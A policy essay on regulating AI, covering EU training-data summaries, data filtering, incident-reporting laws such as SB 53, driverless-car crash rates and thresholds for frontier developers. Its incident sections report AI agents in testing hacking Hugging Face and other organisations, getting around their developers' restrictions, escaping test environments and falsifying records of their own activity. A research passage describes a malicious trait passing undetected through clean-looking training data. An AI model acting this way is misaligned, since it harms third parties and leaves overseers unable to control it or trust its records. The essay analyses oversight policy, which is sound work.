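In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for the public summaries of training content that the EU requires from developers of general-purpose AI models. They found five, counting a Microsoft document that did not claim to be one, and none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). Tech Policy Press suspected that the companies were taking advantage of a period when the duty already applied but the Commission could not yet enforce it (*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, 2026).

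Within a week of enforcement starting, there were 39 public summaries, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80, and the lab thinks 46 models without summaries need one. The prospect of fines probably explains much of the increase, though companies also released more models over this period. The lab grades each summary for transparency (how clear and complete it is) and usefulness (whether people can find, understand and act on it).

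| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

A D+ does not prove that a company broke the law, because the researchers score up to 242 items using weights they chose themselves and count optional fields as mandatory. Readers may also learn little from a summary with a high grade. Bria AI did well with an image model that it says it trained only on licensed data, and the form asks very little about licensed data. And the researchers cannot compare any summary with the dataset it describes.

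OpenAI says it is publishing summaries to comply with the Act, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). Its summary for GPT-6 Astra follows the form but leaves out much of what an outsider would need. Instead of the domain names requested, OpenAI gives kinds of site, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals". The only public dataset it names is Common Crawl, a huge free archive of web pages. Asked whether it had commercial licences for data, OpenAI ticked neither "yes" nor "no" and added a box marked "Other". It also dates its web crawling from about March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed. There may be an innocent explanation, such as older pages that someone else collected, which an official with the crawl logs could check but a reader can't.

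In August the lab reported that no provider had listed the specific websites it crawled, and that most of those using Common Crawl did not say which version. Each version is a dated snapshot that anyone can search, so adding the version number would take a developer almost no work and would let publishers check whether their pages were in the archive.

The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main model. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, but this overstates the decline in disclosure, because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies that disclosed little. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about, and only IBM gave enough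 detail for outsiders to reconstruct its dataset. The scores predate the EU's enforcement powers.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered copyright, safety and cybersecurity, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

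### Harms with a traceable link to data

Copyright disputes are the most closely tied to training data, because the complaint is about the copying itself. A developer's records can establish whether it copied a book, but not whether the copying was lawful. A federal judge in California held that Meta's training on the work of 13 authors without their consent was fair use, and the authors have asked to appeal, arguing that other rulings diverge, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. Better disclosure would have helped them establish what Meta used, but it would not have changed the legal argument.

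Illegal images in training data can also be traced, but not from a summary of the dataset. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory examined LAION-5B, a public list of links to 5.85 billion images that developers had used to train image generators. Thiel compared images with databases of known abuse material and identified 3,226 suspected cases of child sexual abuse imagery. That is about one entry in 1.8 million, too few to show up in a description of the dataset's main sources. Thiel could find them because LAION had published the whole list. LAION later released a cleaned version. If the dataset had been private, only the developer or an inspector could have run the same search.

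The link between data and uneven performance is looser, but researchers can measure it. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford et al., 2022) describes Whisper, an OpenAI system that transcribes speech in many languages, and compares the amount of training audio in each language with the system's error rate. On a logarithmic scale, the amount of audio accounted for 83% of the variation in errors, and the error rate halved with every 16-fold increase in audio. By that rule, a language with 100 hours of audio and a 40% error rate would need about 1,600 hours to reach 20%.

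A regulator could use such figures to predict which groups a product will serve badly. On the EU form, companies only have to describe the languages, and OpenAI described those for GPT-6 Astra as "Multilingual, with strong English coverage" and substantial representation of others. For most other kinds of data, nobody has a rule as good as Whisper's. *Directions of Technical Innovation* gives the example of traffic images. Inspectors can measure how often labellers disagreed about the images, but do not know what that level of disagreement implies for the safety of a self-driving car.

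### Removing hazardous biology

Dangerous capabilities are harder to trace to training data, since a model can combine facts from many harmless documents and acquires some skills through reinforcement learning. But the data matters a great deal when the danger depends on specialist knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained some on the full dataset and others on data from which they had removed text about biological threats, using keywords to find suspect documents and a classifier to judge them. Filtering added less than 1% to the total compute.

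The filtered models had much less knowledge of hazardous biology than unfiltered models but did about as well on unrelated subjects. The researchers tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of biothreat text, over as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. This result is especially useful for downloadable models.

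Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information in its prompt, so a filtered model with a search engine may still help an attacker. The models were also small, each taking about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train, less than one four-hundredth of the EU's threshold. A much larger model might work out more of what the filter removed.

The experiment gives regulators a reason to inspect filtering. An official could run the developer's filter on a sample of the data and count what it misses. The EU form would not prompt this check, because developers use it to describe how they remove illegal content, and most hazardous biology is lawful, published science.

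### Traits that pass through harmless data

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) show why a clean dataset does not guarantee a well-behaved model. They instructed a "teacher" model, a version of GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the outputs that consisted entirely of numbers in the right format, then trained a "student" copy of the original model on 10,000 of them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before this training.

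The same thing happened with a more worrying trait, malice. The researchers used a teacher that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure computer code, and they also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the student's training data. The student still gave malicious answers to almost 10% of a set of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers. An inspector could have read every training example without finding anything wrong, and AI classifiers failed to detect the trait too.

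The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student had different base models. The student seems to absorb the trait by adjusting parameters it shares with the teacher, so the numbers have little effect on a model that started from different parameters. An inspector should ask which model wrote the data and whether that model and the new one started from the same parameters. The EU form is more useful for this than its critics suggest, because it covers both the models that generated synthetic data and any model that the new one modifies. OpenAI names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as generators for GPT-6 Astra, and states that Astra is not a fine-tune of an earlier model. If Astra did start from fresh parameters, it is less likely to have absorbed traits this way. But OpenAI also used internal and third-party models that it does not name.

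Regulators can use a good summary of a model's training data to settle many questions about where the data came from, but they can learn almost nothing from it about how the model will behave. They still have to test the model to find that out.

### Trade secrets and confidential access

Developers object that their choice of data is one of their main competitive advantages. Elon Musk's xAI sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025, arguing that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also argued that the law is too vague, compels speech and takes property without compensation. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The judge found that xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry did not show it was likely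 to win, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI.

The objection is strong when applied to exact proportions or filtering methods, which a rival could copy, but weak when applied to naming Common Crawl, which every rival can download. xAI has now published an EU summary for Grok 4.5, so it can evidently describe its data at some level without ruining its business, though it could reply that California asks for different details.

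Confidential access would meet much of the objection. A developer could publish a short summary and let officials or approved auditors search the full dataset on secure computers. The AI Act already requires developers to keep more detailed documentation for the authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. In the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI, the newspaper's side tried something close to a full search of training data, using machines that OpenAI provided. In November 2024 the newspaper's lawyers told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours on the work and that OpenAI's engineers had erased some of the results, apparently by accident. To guard against such losses, a regulator should keep its own copy of whatever it finds.

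A regulator would also need to know that the dataset on the secure computer is the one the developer used. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that developers save copies of the model at intervals during training. An inspector can then repeat a few stretches of the training with the declared data and check that the results match the saved copies. The paper tests the idea on small language models. Repeating even a short stretch of a frontier model's training would take a lot of computing power, and the inspector would need access to the developer's training code as well as its data.

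## Can regulators act on recorded incidents and accident rates?

Training compute, test scores, user numbers and training data all stand in for harm. Regulators could instead count the harm itself, as they do with road deaths and factory accidents. They would need a definition of an incident, a duty to report each one, and a measure of exposure, which is the amount of use during which an incident could have happened. Then:

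incident rate = reported incidents ÷ exposure

If regulators count incidents without accounting for how much each model is used, they can single out the wrong company, because a widely used model can cause more incidents in total than a riskier model with few users.

Regulators also need to define incidents carefully. The OECD's 2024 paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* separates AI incidents, which have led to harm, from AI hazards, which could plausibly lead to it. Officials can usually agree on whether a system injured someone, but they will argue more about what could plausibly have happened. Still, if a law ignores hazards, regulators get no warning before the first injury.

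### Crashes per mile

Driverless cars are the best case for measuring harm directly. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report driverless-car crashes since 2021. Companies must report a crash if the automated system was running at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so they don't have to decide whether their software was at fault. A 2025 amendment gave them five days to report serious crashes and let them report minor ones monthly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles has long required its own report, within 10 days of any crash that causes injury or damage.

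Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's November 2026 article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. The analysis covered more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but outsiders can check much of it because the company publishes its mileage and the crashes appear in federal records.

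Waymo's researchers explained their method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates*, a 2025 paper by Kusano and colleagues on the first 56.7 million miles. They took Waymo's crashes from the federal reports. For the human crash rate, they divided police-reported crashes by miles driven in the same areas, counting only passenger vehicles on surface streets and giving more weight to the places where Waymo drives most.

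The federal regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo's researchers raised the human crash rate to compensate. If the 82% reduction includes this correction, removing it would still leave a reduction of about 74% (1 − 0.18 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 0.74).

Chance matters much less at this scale. If human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance, an 82% reduction would leave 180. Random variation would move that number by about 26 either way, putting the reduction between 79% and 85%. An earlier study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims instead of police records and found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims over 25.3 million miles, so the result doesn't depend on one kind of record.

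### The freeway ban

California restricted Waymo's driverless cars despite their low accident rate. On 11 November 2026, the state barred them from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. According to Fortune, Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets, where it gives more than half a million rides a week.

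California's decision is compatible with the 82% figure. A few wrong turns into a construction zone would barely change an average over 270 million miles, even if each one could have killed a road worker. Waymo's record in cities is also weak evidence about its safety on freeways, where speeds are higher and it has less experience. The accident rate was good evidence about whether the service as a whole was safer than human drivers, while the individual incidents revealed a fault that was not visible in the average. Regulators need both kinds of evidence, and they can act on a fault long before they have enough data to calculate a new rate.

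Few other uses of AI are as easy to measure as driving. A crash happens at a known time and place, usually damages a car, and often leaves an owner who wants compensation. The company that operates the vehicles records what their sensors detect. Miles driven are a natural measure of exposure. Human drivers do the same job on the same roads, and police have recorded their crashes for decades.

Chatbots have almost none of these advantages. If someone follows bad medical advice from a chatbot and becomes ill a month later, the doctor may never hear about the conversation, and the developer may never hear about the illness. It is unclear whether to measure exposure in users, conversations or pieces of medical advice. There is also no human accident rate to compare with, since nobody knows how often people are harmed by following advice from a website or a friend.

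### Disasters too rare to count

Even on the roads, deaths are much harder to study than injuries because they are rarer. Statisticians use the rule of three when no failure has occurred in *n* independent trials. The 95% upper limit on the chance of failure per trial is then about 3/*n*.

If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For small *p*, that value is about −ln(0.05) ÷ *n*, or roughly 3 ÷ *n*. A surgeon with 300 operations and no deaths therefore can't rule out a death rate of about 1%.

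Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* in 2016. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

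Waymo has now driven about that far, though not without a death. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo did nothing wrong, but a fair comparison has to include such deaths if the human figures do. Each death raises the distance needed:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show parity |
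|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |

The test is also hard to pass. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and one that was 80% safer would still have only a 55% chance. The national average death rate is only a rough comparison for robotaxis, because it includes rural roads and freeways.

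No such count exists for AI catastrophes, and it isn't clear what would count as a trial. Suppose each model is a trial. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was that developers would have released 77 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. If none of the 77 caused a catastrophe, the upper limit on the chance of one would be 3 ÷ 77, or about 4% per model. To bring that limit down to one in a thousand, developers would have to release 3,000 models without a catastrophe.

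Those models would also have to be alike, but each new one can do things its predecessors couldn't. Waymo has a milder version of this problem whenever it updates its software or enters a new city. Even a count of zero can be disputed. For example, outsiders do not know what part, if any, Anthropic's Claude played in the strike on the school in Minab.

A clean record is therefore weak evidence that the next model is safe. Regulators who worry about catastrophes have to learn from smaller failures and near misses, which happen more often, and they depend on companies to report them.

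### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal testing broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, describe the break-in as the first known autonomous cyber incident carried out by AI systems not yet available to the public. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible. Nobody was hurt, and the financial damage was limited.

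A state trying to understand AI risk would want to hear about an incident like this. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* explains that SB 53 is meant to generate evidence for future policy. Yet the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of incident:

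| Event | Further condition | Did the breach meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (its trained parameters) without permission | Death or bodily injury | No |
| A developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | No |
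| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | It happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Doubtful |

All four apply only to models above the law's compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said the law missed the breach because of the compute threshold. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, emphasizes a different condition, that companies generally have to report a loss of control or unauthorized access when it leads to injury or damage.

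The injury and damage conditions clearly excluded the breach from three of the four categories, however much compute the models used. The fourth, the rule on deception, doesn't require anyone to be hurt. Arnold and Llerena examine each of its conditions. The models got around OpenAI's restrictions, but they may only have been using every available means to complete the task, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they did. The rule excludes tests designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking ability, so the breach arguably met that condition. The hardest condition to satisfy was that the breach "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", since most improvements in capability could increase risk to some degree.

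Later evidence makes the deception easier to establish. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, some of the agents falsified records of their own activity. The main remaining obstacle is the catastrophic-risk condition. It is a poor condition for a reporting duty because a company would often need a full investigation to know whether it applied, and the report is supposed to be made before that investigation.

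It is unknown whether the compute threshold excluded the breach. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes in its proposed amendments to SB 53 that public data do not show whether the internal model mainly responsible used more or less than 10^26 operations. The threshold alone would have excluded the breach only if every model involved was below it.

McCandlish's explanation is therefore possible but unproven, and it is incomplete even if it is correct. If legislators had removed only the compute threshold, the law might still not have covered the breach, because nobody was injured and it is doubtful that the deception rule applied. Removing only the injury conditions would probably have made the breach count as a loss of control, provided that one of the models was above the 10^26 threshold. California has to change both to be sure of receiving a report of the next such incident. New York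 and Illinois have to do the same, because their laws define a critical safety incident in the same words.

### Widening the duty

A month after the breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against in 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI wants developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. The proposal would cover only conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise that organization's confidential information.

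The word "could" is an improvement, because a company would not have to wait for harm before reporting. But the definition fits OpenAI's accident rather closely. It would leave out a model that escaped its developer's controls without attacking anyone else, and a foreign government's theft of a model's weights. An expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI may also gain from stricter rules, since smaller competitors would find the monitoring harder to afford. That is a reason to examine the cost of monitoring, but a weak objection to reporting, which costs little.

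In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). In November, the resulting review recommended that the state expand incident reporting and make broader changes to safety standards and oversight. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

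LawAI's amendments would define incidents by observable events. A developer would have to report unauthorized access to unreleased weights, a model's circumvention of its controls, an autonomous cyberattack, or damage to critical infrastructure, whether or not anyone was hurt. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations and those still in training. As with the 30-second rule for driverless cars, the company would report what happened and officials would judge its significance.

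The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that three of the four triggers in the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, require no harm: unauthorized access to weights, deception of the developer and loss of control. Arnold and Llerena would go beyond such lists because "loss of control" and "deception" are hard to prove. They want companies to report whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of risk, such as unexpected abilities in biology or hacking, or a failure of safeguards.

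A wide definition will produce reports of trivial events, but false alarms are tolerable when the duty is this light. More seriously, a company can avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. LawAI would therefore require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, and to report near misses and anything else they consider important to public safety. This last duty depends on the developer's own judgment, so it is a useful supplement to the list of observable events but could not replace it.

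Each report also contains little information. Under SB 53, a report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the event involved internal use. LaRoche's *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (2026) argues that state laws require reports without saying what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. Arnold and Llerena list facts officials would need about the Hugging Face breach, including how secure the test environment was, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether there had been earlier warnings. LawAI's proposal would let the state demand records and testimony, and would require developers to preserve the evidence for five years.

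The EU did receive a report from OpenAI, but it is unclear whether the breach counts as a serious incident under the AI Act. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. As LawAI explains, "property" seems to mean physical objects, and the breach damaged none. The European Commission's guidelines also count serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines do not bind companies or courts.

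It is unclear how far the Act applies to internal models, but this mattered less here because OpenAI's publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved in the breach. A similar breach involving only internal models might go unreported. OpenAI did not tell the EU about a May incident involving RubyGems, a registry of software packages, and it has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

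### What voluntary records can show

For incidents these laws don't cover, the public relies on what companies, victims and journalists choose to reveal. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article, shows how uneven disclosure is. Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organizations during testing, and Meta disclosed a similar case soon afterwards. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. The research lab Transluce, rather than OpenAI, reported that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had tried to hack a US Education Department website. Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the health portal breach.

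Several of these incidents happened in May or June, but a chart by date of disclosure would show a sudden increase from July onwards. Companies searched their records after the Hugging Face breach, and journalists started asking questions, so at least part of the apparent increase is due to more searching.

Public databases collect such cases on a larger scale. The AI Incident Database, which started in 2020, accepts alleged harms and near harms involving AI, mostly from news reports. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in it for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. That increase could come from more dangerous systems, wider use or greater press interest, because the total combines all of them:

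recorded incidents = uses × incidents per use × share recorded

Suppose that in one year chatbot use doubles, incidents per use fall by a quarter, and the share of incidents recorded in the database rises from 4% to 5%. Recorded incidents would increase by 88% (2 × 0.75 × 1.25 = 1.875), even though each use had become safer.

Comparing companies by their recorded incidents is just as risky. A developer that investigates its models' behaviour and publishes the results will have more entries than one that does neither. If officials or voters treat the higher count as proof of a worse record, they give companies a reason not to publish. Harms that journalists are unlikely to report, such as a wrongly rejected loan application, will also rarely appear in the database, even if they are common.

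These collections are still useful for learning what can go wrong. A single well-documented case proves that a kind of failure can happen, and several similar cases can reveal a shared cause. The Meta incident, for example, involved a test environment run by the security company Irregular, and Anthropic had disclosed the problem with it a week earlier. Another developer using Irregular could have acted on that disclosure immediately, without knowing how common such failures were.

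American aviation has relied on voluntary reports since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send confidential accounts of mistakes and near misses to a system run by NASA, in exchange for some protection from penalties. NASA uses the accounts to find hazards, but warns that they can't show how often a problem occurs. LawAI suggests similar protection for AI developers that report to the EU. This could bring in more reports, but legislators would have to make sure that a company couldn't escape responsibility for serious negligence just by reporting it.

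Even with better reporting, regulators would need data on exposure to calculate accident rates. SB 53 does not require incident reports to include how many agents were running, for how long, or what internet access they had. Developers could take these figures from their own logs, much as Waymo takes miles from its cars. Without this data, a company that doubled its testing and had twice as many incidents would appear to have become less safe.

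## Do laws that combine several measures select the right models?

Compute thresholds miss efficient models, user counts come too late, and incident records are little guide to disasters that haven't happened yet. Legislators have therefore begun to combine measures, most often by adding a condition on the developer's finances to a training compute threshold.

American legislators have mostly copied a single compute figure, 10^26 operations. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* traces it to President Biden's 2023 executive order, signed when no model on the market had used that much compute. The paper finds no strong technical basis for the figure. California, New York and Illinois have since used it in laws that AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

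Anthropic (2026) proposed a different formula in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said its draft federal bill translates the framework into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

| Law or proposal | What brings a model or developer under it | Who can change the trigger | Status |
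|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | The Commission, by delegated act | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The Legislature, after yearly advice from a state department | In force |
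| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations, in California's wording | The state legislature | Enacted, then amended in March 2026 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations, in California's wording | The state legislature | Enacted |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (safety duties) | At least 10^26 FLOP, plus conditions on how advanced the system is and how serious its effects are | The government, by presidential decree | In force since January 2026 |
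| China's generative AI measures (filing) | A public service able to influence opinion or mobilize people, with no numerical line | The Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | In force since August 2023 |
| FRONTIER Act (US House bill) | More than 10^26 operations, with duties that increase with the developer's size | The Commerce Department, by rule | Introduced in July 2026 and referred to two committees |
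| Anthropic's framework and draft bill | More than 10^25 FLOP, and either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending | An agency would review the criteria every year | Draft leaked in October 2026, now under revision |

The EU's threshold is the only one in the table that lets officials correct mistakes in both directions for individual models. A developer whose model is above 10^25 FLOP can argue that it is less capable than the most advanced models. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, after considering factors such as its size, test results and number of users. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a candidate. This is a good design, although companies have a strong incentive to argue that their models should be excluded, and nobody has an equally strong incentive to argue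 for including one.

China's filing rule depends on who can use a service, so it doesn't cover models that a company keeps for itself. Before filing, the provider must assess the model's security. The technical standard for this assessment requires the model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which the LessWrong post *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* rates as the best-drafted federal AI bill so far. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would have to publish a safety framework, and the very largest would also have to hire licensed outside verifiers (Restrepo 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). LawAI reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model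 had persuaded her to support it. But the bill's trigger is still training compute, which doesn't measure hacking ability.

### Revenue, training cost and research spending

Revenue is the easiest of the three financial measures to check. Accountants already audit it, companies report it to tax authorities, and most people know what it means. It is also somewhat related to harm, because a company with high AI revenue usually has many customers who would suffer from a fault. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it defended the exemption for smaller companies by saying they are "less likely to develop powerful models".

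A revenue test can miss a company that has a powerful model but nothing to sell. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without releasing a product, so the test would have missed it. The test would also miss a laboratory that gives its models away.

Which developers a law covers also depends on how it defines revenue. SB 53 counts the gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates from every source, so a supermarket chain that trained a large enough model would be a "large frontier developer". Anthropic's framework counts only revenue from AI, which is closer to what legislators care about but harder to audit, since a company that adds AI to its office software has to decide how much of the subscription price to attribute to AI.

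The final version of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Legislators added the cost condition because critics expected cheaper computing to bring ordinary models over a fixed compute threshold.

A cost condition raises the effective compute threshold as hardware gets cheaper. At the price Heim and Koessler assumed, about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, $100 million buys 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If the price halves, $100 million buys 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP. This suits a law aimed only at the biggest projects of the day, but it is a mistake in a law aimed at a particular dangerous ability, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for that ability while the threshold rises.

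A law that measures research spending can cover a company that has not sold anything yet. Research spending also includes failed experiments and work on algorithms that no single training run would show. But private companies rarely publish their research spending, and they have some freedom to decide what counts as research.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball, the critic of compute thresholds, and legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that company size should replace model-based triggers, not just supplement them. Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

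Part of their case for company-based laws is that compute is a poor proxy for capability. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used too little compute for SB 1047 to cover it. They also describe a problem that will grow: a company could use a covered model to discover a better training method, then use that method to train an equally capable model below the compute threshold. Legislators would have to decide whether the law should cover the second model too, and whether the answer changes if human researchers did half the work. A company-based law avoids the question because the same company made both models.

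Their more original argument is that some dangers do not arise from any one model alone. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also combine a capable agent that lacks knowledge of weapons with a weaker model that has it. Regulators could miss all of these dangers if a rule had them examine each model separately.

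Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. American law often regulates banks and insurers as institutions because their products change quickly and a failure in the firm can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulators approve individual products, since a pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A chatbot is more like a bank's product, because its developer keeps changing it and attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate it.

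They also reject regulating frontier AI mainly through a list of uses. A Texas bill, HB 1709, defined a regulated decision so broadly that a small business might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media. That example is a good argument against loose drafting, but a weaker one against lists of specific uses, such as the EU's.

The main objection to company-based triggers is that a small or foreign developer can build a capable model. DeepSeek-V3, for example, used about 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the most serious risks to come from companies at the frontier, of which they count only five to ten in the United States. That is a reasonable expectation about who will first create a new danger, but it is a poor guide to who will have the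 same ability two years later.

Foreign developers are also harder to regulate, whichever measure the law uses. An American agency can demand accounts from a company with offices in California, but it has much less power over a laboratory in Hangzhou that publishes a model for anyone to download.

Company-level measures need not be financial. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes making companies use a minimum share of their compute, such as 70%, to serve outside customers. It also proposes letting a company use a model for AI research only if it finished training the model at least nine months earlier. An auditor could check a completion date more easily than almost anything else about a model. The paper describes these rules as imperfect proxies for lowering risk. They aim to slow development, which is a much heavier duty than reporting.

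### What "and" and "or" do

Adding a condition to a law with "and" can only reduce the number of models it covers, and adding one with "or" can only increase it. In the earlier invented example, 10 of the 200 models were dangerous, and a compute threshold flagged 40 models, 8 of them dangerous. Suppose a company-size test flags 50 models, 7 of them dangerous, and 25 models meet both conditions, 6 of them dangerous.

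| Trigger | Models flagged | Dangerous models caught | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 40 | 8 | 80% | 20% |
| Size alone | 50 | 7 | 70% | 14% |
| Compute and size | 25 | 6 | 60% | 24% |
| Compute or size | 65 | 9 | 90% | 14% |

Compared with a compute threshold alone, requiring models to exceed a size threshold as well covers 13 fewer harmless models but misses 2 dangerous ones. Covering models that exceed either threshold adds 1 dangerous model and 24 harmless ones. Requiring either threshold is better when the law asks only for a short notification form, and requiring both is better when it demands an expensive yearly audit.

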